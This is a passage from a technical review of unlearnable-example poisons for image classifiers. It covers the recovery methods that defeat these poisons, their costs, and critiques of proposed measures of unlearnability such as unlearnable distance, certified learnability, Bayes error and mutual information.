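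Liu and colleagues' results fit this. Accuracy on EM was 25.75% at compression quality 90 and 80.94% at quality 10, though compression at quality 10 also lowered accuracy on clean data from 91.45% to 83.90%. Milder compression was enough to counter some poisons. At quality 30, accuracy was 87.08% on SEP and 87.64% on AR, compared with 87.67% on clean data. PIL and NTGA resisted compression better, with accuracies of 76.71% and 74.64% at quality 10.

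Orthogonal projection targets class-wise perturbations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for 20 epochs, which gives one list of 3,072 weights for each class. With OPS, these weights single out the altered pixels. The method then removes the part of every image that lies along these ten directions:

$$x_r = (I - QQ^\top)\,x$$

The columns of $Q$ are ten perpendicular directions that span the same space as the weights. If the perturbation $\delta$ lies in that space, then $(I - QQ^\top)(x+\delta) = (I - QQ^\top)\,x$, so the projection removes $\delta$ completely. The projection raised accuracy from 15.35% to 87.94% on OPS and from 14.49% to 89.98% on class-wise EM. On clean data it lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 90.16%.

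It is much less effective when a linear classifier can't isolate the perturbations from the photographs. Accuracy was only 14.74% on TAP and 13.03% on AR, even though TAP's perturbations are linearly separable on their own.

CUDA needs another approach because it blurs images instead of adding a pattern to them. Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened each image with a small filter whose weights varied at random, so images of the same class no longer shared the same blur. They then kept only the lowest 30% of spatial frequencies, discarding the finest detail.

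On CIFAR-10, random sharpening alone raised accuracy by about 6 points and frequency filtering alone by 14, but together they raised it from 23.25% to 78.53%. On a hundred ImageNet classes, they raised it from 2.68% to 43.08%, still far below the 81.76% from clean training. Kim and Sandoval-Segura compare these results with ordinary clean training, so it is unclear how much the same processing lowers accuracy on clean images.

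### Changing the training

Adversarial training leaves the downloaded images alone and changes what the network has to learn. At each step it looks for the alteration $\eta$, within a radius $\rho$, that raises the network's loss most, and trains on the altered image. If the radius is at least as large as the perturbation budget, one of the permitted alterations is $\eta = -\delta$, which restores the clean image. Therefore

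$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \rho} \ell\big(f(x+\delta+\eta),\,y\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big).$$

A network with a low adversarial loss on the poisoned images must also have a low loss on the clean originals, even though the trainer never sees them. This guarantee covers the training images but not the test set, and real adversarial training only approximates the maximum loss with a few steps.

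In practice, adversarial training restores most of the lost accuracy. With a radius of 8/255, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues raised accuracy from 24.56% to 85.64% on EM and from 7.96% to 85.32% on TAP. The same training lowered accuracy on clean data from 94.37% to 87.16%.

The inequality also helps explain the two main exceptions. REM noise has a budget of 8/255 and still lowers accuracy when the radius is smaller than that. Liu and colleagues got 42.84% accuracy on REM at a radius of 4/255 and 82.67% at 8/255. OPS changes its one pixel by 0.68 of the full range on average, more than twenty times the usual radius, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got only 11.77% on it. A trainer can't simply enlarge the radius to cover such a change, because accuracy on clean data fell to 60.15% when Liu and colleagues used a radius of only 16/255.

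*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes staged training, which uses the early epochs, when a network still learns from the images themselves. To detect the end of this phase without clean images, the method measures how tightly the network's features cluster by class on 1,000 poisoned training images after each epoch. A network that has learned the shortcut produces unusually tight clusters.

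If the clusters are too neat, the method returns to the previous checkpoint and slows learning in the early layers. It multiplies the learning rate of layer $i$ by

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,l - i/(\beta\tau)}},$$

where $l$ is the number of layers, $\tau$ counts how often this has happened, and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. The factor is close to 0 for layers before $\beta\tau l$ and close to 1 for those after it. On CIFAR-10, $\beta$ is one half, so the first detection nearly freezes the first half of the network.

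The full procedure also changes colours at random, converts some images to greyscale, and ends with a round of fine-tuning. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 19.93% to 87.05% on EM, from 6.82% to 85.08% on TAP, and from 21.71% to 76.19% on OPS. On clean data, accuracy rose from 92.41% to 93.79%.

Much of the method's accuracy on EM depends on the colour changes. Without them or the fine-tuning, staged training reached only 58.63% on EM, compared with about 82% on REM and AR. The method is also less reliable on other networks. DenseNet-121 reached only 45.13% on OPS and 46.63% on TAP.

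Other methods rely on strong data augmentation. UEraser, which Tianrui Qin and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several randomly distorted copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. It uses three kinds of distortion, including shuffled colour channels.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, search up to 18 operations instead. They train a network on the poisoned data until it depends on the shortcut, then use gradients to find the combinations of operations that raise its loss the most without changing the picture too much. An operation that destroys the shortcut should raise the loss sharply.

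On EM, the learned combinations gave 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.29% for random combinations of the same operations. But combinations learned on EM gave only 22.10% on AR, where random ones gave 48.01%. Learning them on NTGA raised accuracy on NTGA from 54.95% to 85.88%, so the trainer has to repeat the search for each poison. UEraser needed no search and beat the learned combinations on all six poisons, with accuracies from 83.88% to 90.21%. However, it was less accurate on clean data, with 91.93% compared with 95.57% for the learned combinations.

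These are the main recoveries on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, each with its cost on clean data:

| Recovery method | Poison | Accuracy on poisoned data | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | EM | 24.82% → 89.15% | 91.45% → 88.84% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | EM | 24.82% → 80.94% | 91.45% → 83.90% |
| Adversarial training | EM | 24.56% → 85.64% | 94.37% → 87.16% |
| Adversarial training | TAP | 7.96% → 85.32% | 94.37% → 87.16% |
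| Orthogonal projection | OPS | 15.35% → 87.94% | 94.37% → 90.16% |
| Staged training (full) | EM | 19.93% → 87.05% | 92.41% → 93.79% |

In every row, the poisoned data ends up within 7 points of clean data that went through the same procedure.

### Which poisons hold up best

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 poisons, including their own DUNE, against seven recovery methods. One was diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to rebuild each picture without the perturbation. They also tested seven of the poisons against combined methods. The table ranks nine of the 13 poisons before and after recovery, with 1 as the strongest.

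| Poison | Plain training | Rank | Best recovery | Rank | Most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 9.42% | 1 | 82.59% | 4 | Diffusion purification |
| AR | 11.68% | 2 | 87.16% | 6 | Diffusion purification |
| DUNE | 13.26% | 3 | 67.97% | 1 | Colour normalisation and JPEG |
| EM | 18.26% | 4 | 89.09% | 8 | Greyscale |
| LSP | 22.73% | 5 | 89.73% | 9 | Orthogonal projection |
| OPS | 25.32% | 6 | 88.98% | 7 | Orthogonal projection |
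| CUDA | 25.48% | 7 | 72.02% | 2 | Random matrix transformation |
| REM | 25.81% | 8 | 82.05% | 3 | Diffusion purification |
| TAP | 31.41% | 9 | 86.33% | 5 | Diffusion purification |

Across all 13 poisons, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.07. Accuracy after plain training is therefore almost useless for predicting which poison will work best when the training changes.

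CUDA and DUNE were the poisons most resistant to changes in training, and both exceed the usual budget, CUDA with its blur and DUNE with its colour shift. The trainer can reach at least 82% accuracy against every other poison in the comparison.

A trainer who knows about the colour shift can mostly undo it. Adding a constant $c$ to a colour channel also adds $c$ to the channel's average, so subtracting the average removes the shift. Wang, Zhang and colleagues normalised each colour channel this way before JPEG compression, which raised accuracy on DUNE from 28.88% with JPEG alone to 67.97%. They also tried adding random noise and random colour shifts, but accuracy stayed below 30%. So the failure of one tailored method is weak evidence that others will fail.

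Wang, Zhang and colleagues emphasise average accuracy across recovery methods, which favours DUNE more than worst-case accuracy does. On a hundred ImageNet classes, the average was 16.67% for DUNE and 31.50% for REM. But the average includes methods that fail, which a trainer has no reason to use. UEraser reached 49.22% on DUNE and 51.64% on REM, so a trainer who chose the best method would do about equally well on both.

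Even the highest accuracy reported in one paper can be too low, because recovery methods need tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported 22.79% accuracy for UEraser on SEP, while Dang, Sura and Xiong reported 89.74%. The first group trained for 80 epochs and the second for 200, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers who propose a poison have little incentive to tune the methods that defeat it, so worst-case accuracy should include results from other papers.

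PIL was not in this comparison. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models trained on PIL-poisoned data reached at most 83.36% accuracy, with adversarial training at 4/255, compared with 86.41% for clean data. PIL and SEP both stay within 8/255 and withstand greyscale, but neither withstands every method.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Most experiments train a network from random parameters, but in practice people often fine-tune one that has already learned to classify other images on their own data. *When Priors Backfire* tested this case with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison includes two further poisons, TUE (transferable unlearnable examples) and GUE (game unlearnable examples).

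| Training data (CIFAR-10) | From random parameters | From a pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | not given | 84.10% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| REM | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| EM | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

On the scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means accuracy no better than guessing, pretraining reduces TUE to 0.02 and EM to 0.30, but GUE still scores 0.82. However, GUE's resistance depends on the network, since a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy on it. The ceiling of 84.10% is also lower than the 91% to 94% that ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained from random parameters, so this fine-tuning recipe itself lowers accuracy.

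Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that accuracy depends on which pretrained layers the trainer freezes. Freezing the first two of ResNet-18's four blocks gave 79.27% accuracy on AR and 64.93% on EM, compared with 90.54% on clean data. Freezing the last two gave only 12.41% on AR.

Their explanation is that early layers trained on natural photographs respond mostly to broad shapes and smooth shading, while relatively more of the poisons' energy is in fine detail. In the frozen early blocks, the features of a clean image and its poisoned copy had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so little of the perturbation reached the layers still being trained. Staged training also works by protecting the early layers, which supports this explanation.

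A pretrained network already has many visual features before it trains on the poisoned photographs, so a high score doesn't show that it learned its features from those photographs. It did have to learn from the poisoned data which features go with which label. If the owner wants to stop a competitor from building a working classifier, a high score means the poison has failed, wherever the features came from.

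BAIT is the reply that *When Priors Backfire* proposes. It starts from a pretrained surrogate and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta \in \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big).$$

The superscripts $i$ and $j$ are different classes. The first problem puts the perturbation of class $j$ on an image of class $i$ and adjusts the perturbation until the network classifies the image as $j$. For example, the frog perturbation has to make a network that already recognises ships classify a ship as a frog. The second problem imitates the trainer by fine-tuning the network on images of class $i$ with that class's perturbation and the correct label. The search begins with wrong classes that the network rates as likely and ends with the least likely ones.

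BAIT keeps its perturbations within 8/255 and left accuracy between 14.40% and 22.14% on four pretrained networks. It also worked when the trainer's network was pretrained on different data than the surrogate, leaving 20.58% accuracy after pretraining on CIFAR-100. Poisons built around one pretrained network often work less well when the trainer starts from a different one. Those that Wang, Ni and colleagues made for one set of ImageNet weights left 28% accuracy on the same weights but at least 45% on others.

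JPEG compression had little effect on BAIT down to quality 20, where accuracy was 27.48%. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68.08%, within 6 points of the 73.95% for clean data. *When Priors Backfire* argues that compression this strong visibly damages the pictures, but that matters little to a trainer who only wants a working classifier. Because BAIT's perturbations are class-wise, orthogonal projection is another obvious test.

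### Time and cost

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022), which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue against relying on any of these poisons. An owner can't change a photograph after others have downloaded it, and a trainer can store it and wait, so its perturbation has to withstand every recovery method invented later. Since the set of known methods only grows, worst-case accuracy for a published dataset can rise but never fall. A better poison developed later protects only photographs that the owner hasn't published yet.

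Results so far support this argument. REM was presented in 2022 as a poison that withstands adversarial training. A year later, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues defeated it by changing the training settings, and they also introduced the projection that defeats OPS. CUDA appeared in 2023, and Kim and Sandoval-Segura recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024. Anyone who had already published photographs with these perturbations could not have updated them.

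How much this matters depends on how long the photographs stay valuable. A few years of protection may be enough for a shop's pictures of this season's clothes, but it is less useful for portraits, because a face stays recognisable for much longer.

Liu and colleagues argue that a poison like PIL can be worthwhile even if a trainer can defeat it, because defeating it takes extra work. They accept that models will always find some way to relearn from images that keep their visual content. But they count PIL as a practical success if the trainer has to use adversarial training and still gets lower accuracy, especially since PIL takes the owner so little computation to make.

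Dang, Hu and colleagues compared training times. Averaged over six networks on EM data, plain training took 0.71 hours, UEraser 1.51 hours, a method based on diffusion models 2.22 hours, full staged training 3.61 hours, and adversarial training 5.30 hours. The sevenfold increase from plain to adversarial training is trivial for a small network on CIFAR-10, but could deter someone who trains a large model on millions of images.

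However, a trainer needs only the easiest method that works. For EM that is greyscale conversion, which takes almost no computing time and lowers accuracy by less than 3 points. For SEP it is moderate JPEG compression, and for OPS it is a linear classifier and a projection. REM reverses the intended balance of effort, since the owner spends hours generating a perturbation that JPEG compression largely removes.

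The cost argument is stronger for PIL, because converting to greyscale fails and JPEG compression leaves accuracy about 7 points below its ceiling. It is also stronger when a trainer has no clean test images and so can't tell which method has worked. In either case, the poison protects the photographs only if recovering them costs more than they are worth to the trainer, or more than getting similar pictures elsewhere.

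## Are there better measures than accuracy?

A network can have low accuracy and still have learned useful features, and its accuracy depends heavily on how it was trained. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures of unlearnability. Unlearnable distance counts how many layers respond strongly to training. Certified learnability gives an upper bound on the accuracy of networks whose weights are close to those of a poisoned network. Bayes error estimates how much the classes overlap, and mutual information compares a network's features for clean and poisoned images.

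### Unlearnable distance

Ye and colleagues object that accuracy measures the result of training on a poison but not what causes it, and that it applies to only one task. They use the training loss instead. If small changes to a network's parameters barely change its loss on the training images, training on those images achieves little, so they consider the data unlearnable.

To measure it, they freeze every layer except one and search for the small change to that layer that moves the loss most. They call the size of that movement sharpness-aware learnability (SAL):

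$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l, t) = \max_{\|v\|_2 \le 0.05} \big|L(\theta_l + v;\, D_{\text{tr}}) - L(\theta_l;\, D_{\text{tr}})\big|$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the set of parameters in layer $l$ after epoch $t$, $v$ is the change, and $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the training data, which for a poisoned network is the poisoned images. The search for $v$ takes ten steps.

Ye and colleagues then set a threshold that separates high SAL values from low ones. They train a network on clean data and compute SAL for every layer after every epoch. For each epoch, they sort the values into two groups with k-means clustering, which places two centres so that every value lies close to one of them. The threshold is the average of these centres over all epochs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report a threshold of 2.57.

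Anything above the threshold counts as learnable. The paper calls these "learnable parameters", although the formula gives one value for a whole layer. The unlearnable distance (UD) is then a ratio:

$$\text{UD} = \frac{\text{average learnable count when training on the poison}}{\text{average learnable count when training on clean data}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the average number of learnable layers is 3.32 for clean data and 0.62 for EM, so EM's distance is 0.187. A distance of 1 means that the poisoned network has as many learnable layers as the clean one. Despite the name, a lower distance means a better poison.

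| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 UD | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.11% | 1 | 69.13% | 1 |
| OPS | 11.98% | 0.157 | 3.30% | 1.430 |
| EM | 26.52% | 0.187 | 1.20% | 0.011 |
| DC (an early poison made by an autoencoder) | 18.51% | 0.301 | 5.00% | 1.828 |
| LSP | 10.23% | 0.343 | 4.40% | 1.796 |
| REM | 30.26% | 0.464 | 4.90% | 1.280 |
| TAP | 29.85% | 1.639 | 1.20% | 2.269 |

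TAP stands out on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is an ordinary adversarial attack, which keeps the network learning the wrong things, and not a true unlearnable dataset. The experiments with a retrained last layer support this conclusion, since TAP left the most usable features. They don't support the rest of the ranking, because retraining the last layer recovered more accuracy from OPS, which has the lowest distance, than from LSP, REM or EM.

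The ImageNet-100 results are harder to accept. Five of the six poisons have a distance above 1, which should mean that the network learned more freely than on clean data, yet all five cut accuracy to 5% or less. EM and TAP leave exactly the same accuracy, but their distances differ by a factor of about 200. Ye and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's richer images may explain the high values, and argue that unlearnability can't be tied directly to test accuracy. That may be so, but they also defend SAL by saying that it agrees well with accuracy, and they can't consistently treat agreement as evidence for the measure while discounting disagreement.

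The distance also changes with the network, rising for EM from 0.187 on ResNet-18 to 1.573 on a vision transformer. Some increase is reasonable, because the transformer did learn more usable features from EM than ResNet-18 did. But a value well above 1 implies that EM images are more learnable than clean ones, even though a transformer trained on them classifies only about a quarter of clean test images correctly.

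Some of the published values for other networks also look like mistakes. The definition divides by the clean count for the same network, but these values appear to use ResNet-18's clean count instead. For OPS on ResNet-50, the paper prints 0.340, which is 1.13 divided by ResNet-18's clean count of 3.32. Dividing by ResNet-50's clean count of 0.69 gives 1.64. All the TAP and OPS values for other networks follow this pattern. The corrected TAP values are 6.04 on ResNet-50 (printed as 1.256) and 1.69 on the vision transformer (printed as 0.584). Ye and colleagues conclude from the printed values that TAP's distance falls as networks get more powerful, but the corrected values don't show this.

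#### What happens when the trainer recovers the data

A good measure of unlearnability should rise when a trainer finds a way to learn from the images. Ye and colleagues computed the distance for several training procedures but did not report the accuracies. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports accuracies for the same procedures on EM data. The two papers' settings may differ in detail, but the differences in accuracy are far too large for that to matter.

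| Training on EM data | UD | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.187 | 24.17% |
| CutOut (blanks out a square of each image) | 0.470 | 22.90% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 0.386 | 27.22% |
| JPEG compression | 0.373 | 82.94% |
| UEraser | 0.127 | 91.41% |
| Adversarial training | 0.120 | 84.57% |

CutOut gives the highest distance and the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training and UEraser restore most of the accuracy, but the distance falls, so by this measure the images became less learnable even though the network learned to classify them. This mismatch is worse with a fairer baseline, adversarial training on clean data, which raises the count from 3.32 to 7.14. Measured against 7.14, EM's distance is only 0.06.

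The likely reason is that SAL uses the loss on the poisoned images, which EM noise is designed to make small. That loss can therefore stay low and flat whether or not the network has also learned what a ship looks like. If so, the distance mostly reflects how easy the poisoned images are to fit, which is a property of the shortcut. The distance may still help to describe how training proceeds, or to pick out poisons like TAP, but a low value is not evidence that a trainer can learn nothing from the images.

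### Certified learnability

Worst-case accuracy is only a lower bound on what a trainer could achieve. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) looks for an upper bound.

They started with an experiment on a ResNet-18 trained on EM data. They fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images while keeping its parameters within a small distance of their starting values. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%. The original model's parameters were therefore very close to those of a good classifier, which a single test score could not show.

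Ideally, the owner would know the best accuracy that any network trained on the poisoned data could reach. Wang and colleagues call this the true learnability and note that nobody can compute it. It would also be useless if taken literally, because their definition allows any learning algorithm, including one that ignores the data and happens to output an excellent classifier, so they have to restrict the set of networks.

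#### Parameter smoothing

They do this by adding random noise to a network's parameters, a technique called parameter smoothing:

1. Train a surrogate on the poisoned data. Shake its parameters with random noise during training, so that it learns to tolerate noise.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter, and measure accuracy on clean test images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the accuracies.
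4. Read off an accuracy near the top of the list. This is the certified learnability.

The theorem determines how near the top. Let $\hat\theta$ be the surrogate's parameters, $v$ a shift in those parameters of length at most $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ the random noise. For every such shift,

$$\Pr_{\epsilon}\big[\text{Acc}(\hat\theta + v + \epsilon) \le B\big] \ge q,$$

where $B$ is the accuracy that a share $\bar q$ of the unshifted noisy networks do not exceed, and

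$$\bar q = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \eta/\sigma\big).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two clouds of random networks overlap heavily if their centres are close together compared with their spread. When they do, high accuracy can't be common in the second cloud if it is very rare in the first.

Wang and colleagues use $q = 0.9$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, the formula gives $\bar q = \Phi(1.28 + 1.25)$, or about 0.994. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence, the limit is the second-highest of the 1,000 accuracies. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and the same shift, $\bar q$ is so close to 1 that 1,000 samples are too few to give a limit. Larger shifts need more noise, but too much noise ruins the networks.

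#### The certified figures

The same paper introduces a poison called PUE (provably unlearnable examples). It is class-wise EM noise, optimised with random noise added to the surrogate's parameters so that networks with similar parameters also do badly. With $\eta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, its certified learnability is 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on a hundred ImageNet classes, all close to chance level.

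The difference from other poisons is much smaller. When Wang and colleagues trained the surrogates on finished CIFAR-10 poisons, the figures were 13.43% for PUE, 13.65% for OPS and 14.33% for EM.

The choice of surrogate makes a bigger difference than the choice of poison. Using perturbations generated in the same way, Wang and colleagues got 9.02% with an ordinary EM surrogate and 15.17% with one that had learned to tolerate noise. They consider the higher figure better because a surrogate that noise easily ruins will miss the good classifiers around it. A low figure can therefore mean that the poison is strong or that the surrogate is fragile. Even a network trained on clean data would score about 10% if the noise were large enough. The published figures also include adjustments for differences in accuracy between surrogates, so they are not quite the theorem's raw output.

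#### Which trainers the guarantee covers

Adding random noise to any centre within a distance of 1 from the surrogate gives a network that has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the limit. Otherwise, its accuracy could be anything. The theorem does not guarantee that every network within that distance performs badly, though a reader might take "certified" to mean this.

The difference is large because networks have so many parameters. ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to each one moves the network a distance of about $0.8 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}$, or 2,650. Almost none of the random draws land within a distance of 1 from the surrogate.

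A trainer's network isn't a random draw either, because training is a search for the rare parameters that work well. The theorem limits only how often random draws exceed 13.72% accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on their poison from different random starts and found that corresponding parameters differed with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two such networks are therefore about 33 apart, which is much more than the permitted shift but much less than typical noise. They argue that the certified set still covers these networks because the noise could produce parameters in that range, but Gaussian noise could in principle produce any parameters.

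Their own recovery experiments show the gap. They trained networks normally on the poisons, then fine-tuned them on 20% of the clean training images:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally on EM | 11.89% | 78.55% | 100% |
| Trained normally on PUE | 11.62% | 72.37% | 99.55% |
| PUE surrogate | 10.68% | 12.98% | 15.31% |

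Fine-tuning on the test images is cheating, but it is done only to find out whether a good classifier exists near the original network. One does exist near the normally trained networks, and most of the recovery took place within a distance of 1. The surrogate recovers much less, and its 15.31% is close to the certified figure, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the limit is tight. But a trainer has no reason to use the owner's surrogate, and the figure of 13.72% applies to networks near that surrogate, which the owner built to be hard to recover.

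Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They distinguish trainers inside the certified set from general ones outside it, and test the second group only by experiment. They also need clean test images to compute the limit. An owner who can't get the actual test set can use a sample from the same source, which adds about 5 points to the limit with 5,000 images.

### Bayes error

Some classification errors are unavoidable because the available information doesn't settle the answer. The Bayes error is the error rate of an ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of every class for every input and always picks the most likely one:

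$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \max_c\, p(y = c \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose a classifier has to tell 100 cats from 100 dogs using one measurement, which can be low, middle or high. Someone then alters the measurements, moving 20 cats from low to middle and 20 dogs from high to middle.

| Measurement | Cats, dogs before | Unavoidable errors | Cats, dogs after | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
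| Low | 70, 10 | 10 | 50, 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 20, 20 | 20 | 40, 40 | 40 |
| High | 10, 70 | 10 | 10, 50 | 10 |

Before the change, the best rule is to answer "cat" for low and "dog" for high, and guess in the middle. This rule makes 40 errors in 200, so the Bayes error is 20%. After the change, the Bayes error is 30%, so no classifier can have a lower error rate on the altered measurements.

Zhang and colleagues built their poison by raising the Bayes error, and they propose the Bayes error as a measure of unlearnability. They argue that a higher Bayes error makes data harder to learn from, whatever algorithm the trainer uses.

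#### Estimating and raising it

No two photographs are identical, so nobody can count how often the same photograph is a cat or a dog. Zhang and colleagues let similar images vote instead. For image $i$, the estimated probability of class $c$ is

$$\hat p(c \mid x_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}[y_j = c]\; s(x_j, x_i)}{\sum_{j \ne i} s(x_j, x_i)},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_j = c]$ is 1 if image $j$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a similarity score that falls as two images get further apart. For photographs, they measure the distance between features from a ResNet-18 and not between pixels. Subtracting the largest probability from 1 for each image and averaging gives the estimated Bayes error.

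Because this estimate has a gradient, it can be raised step by step. Each step moves every image in the direction that increases the estimate, then clips each pixel value to within 8/255 of the original. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%. Clean test accuracy was 28.12% for ResNet-18 and between 18.14% and 30.54% for four other networks.

The estimator works well on simple problems. For two overlapping bell curves in one dimension, it gave 14.26% when the true value was 14.27%. The theory doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on photographs, because the limit on the estimator's error includes a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma^d}$, where $n$ is the number of images, $\sigma$ is the width of the similarity score and $d$ is the number of features. With 512 features and a width of 0.5, $\sqrt{\sigma^d}$ is $2^{-256}$, so no realistic number of images would make the term small.

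The CIFAR-10 figures raise doubts too. The estimate for clean images, supposedly an error rate that no classifier can beat, is 5.65%, but the clean network's error rate was only 4.88%. People can still recognise the poisoned photographs, so a classifier as good as a person would make few mistakes on them. The figure that rose to 24.53% measures the overlap between classes as one ResNet-18 represents them.

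#### What the theorem guarantees

The proof that the *estimated* Bayes error of the *training* images won't fall requires small steps and a smooth objective. But the objective uses the largest class probability, so it isn't smooth where two classes tie for the largest.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee doesn't cover the clean test images. In the cats and dogs example, the alteration raises the Bayes error by half, but a classifier trained on the altered measurements learns the same rule as before, answering "cat" for low and "dog" for high. It still misclassifies 20% of unaltered animals, so the alteration does no damage.

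A poison can also work well without raising the Bayes error. EM adds a shortcut that makes the label easier to predict from the training image. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, a linear classifier fitted 99.37% of the EM images but only 47.99% of the clean ones. An ideal classifier would make almost no errors on the EM images, so judged by Bayes error, they are more learnable than clean images.

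The theorem therefore can't explain the accuracy of 28.12%. If the Bayes error of the training images were 24.53%, an ideal classifier would still get about 75% of them right. Something else must account for most of the damage, perhaps the false associations that a network forms when images move towards other classes. The damage also depends on the training algorithm, since adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5%. The poison's unusual strength in a half-poisoned dataset deserves attention as an experimental result, but the proof adds little to it.

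### Mutual information

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* asks how much a network's features for a poisoned image reveal about its features for the clean original. Mutual information measures this kind of dependence. For two quantities $Z$ and $Z'$ with a limited number of values, it is

$$I(Z, Z') = \sum_{z,\,z'} p(z,z')\,\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}.$$

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would by chance. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are two yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, the mutual information is 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when they always agree and 0.37 when they agree 90% of the time. It is 0 when they agree half the time, because knowing one then doesn't help predict the other.

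Here $Z$ is the list of features a poisoned network computes from a clean image, and $Z'$ is the list it computes from the poisoned copy. The theory is that a good poison weakens the connection between them. The network's last layer is trained on $Z'$, so it works poorly on $Z$.

#### How to estimate it

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so the paper uses sliced mutual information instead. This method picks one random direction for the clean features and another for the poisoned ones, then projects each list onto its direction to get a single number. It divides the range of each number into 100 bins, counts how often each pair of bins occurs together, and calculates mutual information from the counts. The paper averages the results over 2,000 pairs of directions within each class, then averages over the classes.

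A 100-by-100 grid of bins has 10,000 cells, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images. With so few images per cell, chance patterns look like real dependence and push the estimate up. The absolute values therefore mean little, though comparisons between poisons may still be sound. The paper repeats the measurement with three other estimators and finds similar trends.

#### How well it follows accuracy

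The estimate for clean data is 0.7122. The table shows how far it falls for several kinds of perturbation, first with standard training and then with adversarial training. MI-UE, the paper's own poison, makes a network's features for images of the same class as alike as possible.

| Training data | Accuracy drop, standard | Information drop, standard | Accuracy drop, adversarial | Information drop, adversarial |
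|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.34 | 0.0375 | 0.03 | 0.0524 |
| EM | 70.28 | 0.0722 | 0.53 | 0.0731 |
| AR | 77.04 | 0.1500 | 0.56 | 0.0663 |
| TAP | 83.24 | 0.1251 | 2.40 | 0.0692 |
| MI-UE | 84.50 | 0.2153 | 14.54 | 0.0915 |

Across all ten perturbations in the study, the rank correlation between the two drops under standard training is 0.78. Linear separability had much lower correlations with accuracy, 0.03 when the classifier was given the noise alone and 0.28 when it was given the poisoned images.

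But two of the ten poisons inflate the correlation. Random noise was bound to rank last on both measures, and MI-UE, which was designed to lower mutual information, ranks first on both. Across the other eight, the correlation is 0.57.

The measure also tracks accuracy across networks. For EM, the information drop grows from 0.037 for a linear classifier to 0.072 for ResNet-18, while the accuracy drop grows from 7 points to 70.

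Information drop fails as a measure when the trainer switches to adversarial training. EM's accuracy drop shrinks from 70.28 points to 0.53, but its information drop stays the same, at about 0.07. The same information drop can therefore occur with a ruined network or a good one. The paper interprets these results more favourably because the poisons' information drops come closer to that of random noise under adversarial training. For EM, this is true only because random noise's information drop rose. The measure did better with UEraser, where EM's information drop fell to 0.0439, close to the 0.0402 for random noise.

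#### Does losing information cause the damage?

The best evidence that mutual information affects unlearnability comes from an experiment that changed it deliberately. Adding a penalty on mutual information to EM lowered the estimated mutual information from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and clean test accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. The same penalty had a smaller effect on TAP, where accuracy was already close to chance. MI-UE itself reduced accuracy to 9.95%, and to 10.49% with half the usual perturbation budget. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the noise.

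The paper also offers a theorem. Under several assumptions, including features that follow a Gaussian distribution within each class, it shows that

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{poisoned}} - 4\,I(Z,Z') + 4\,H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d.$$

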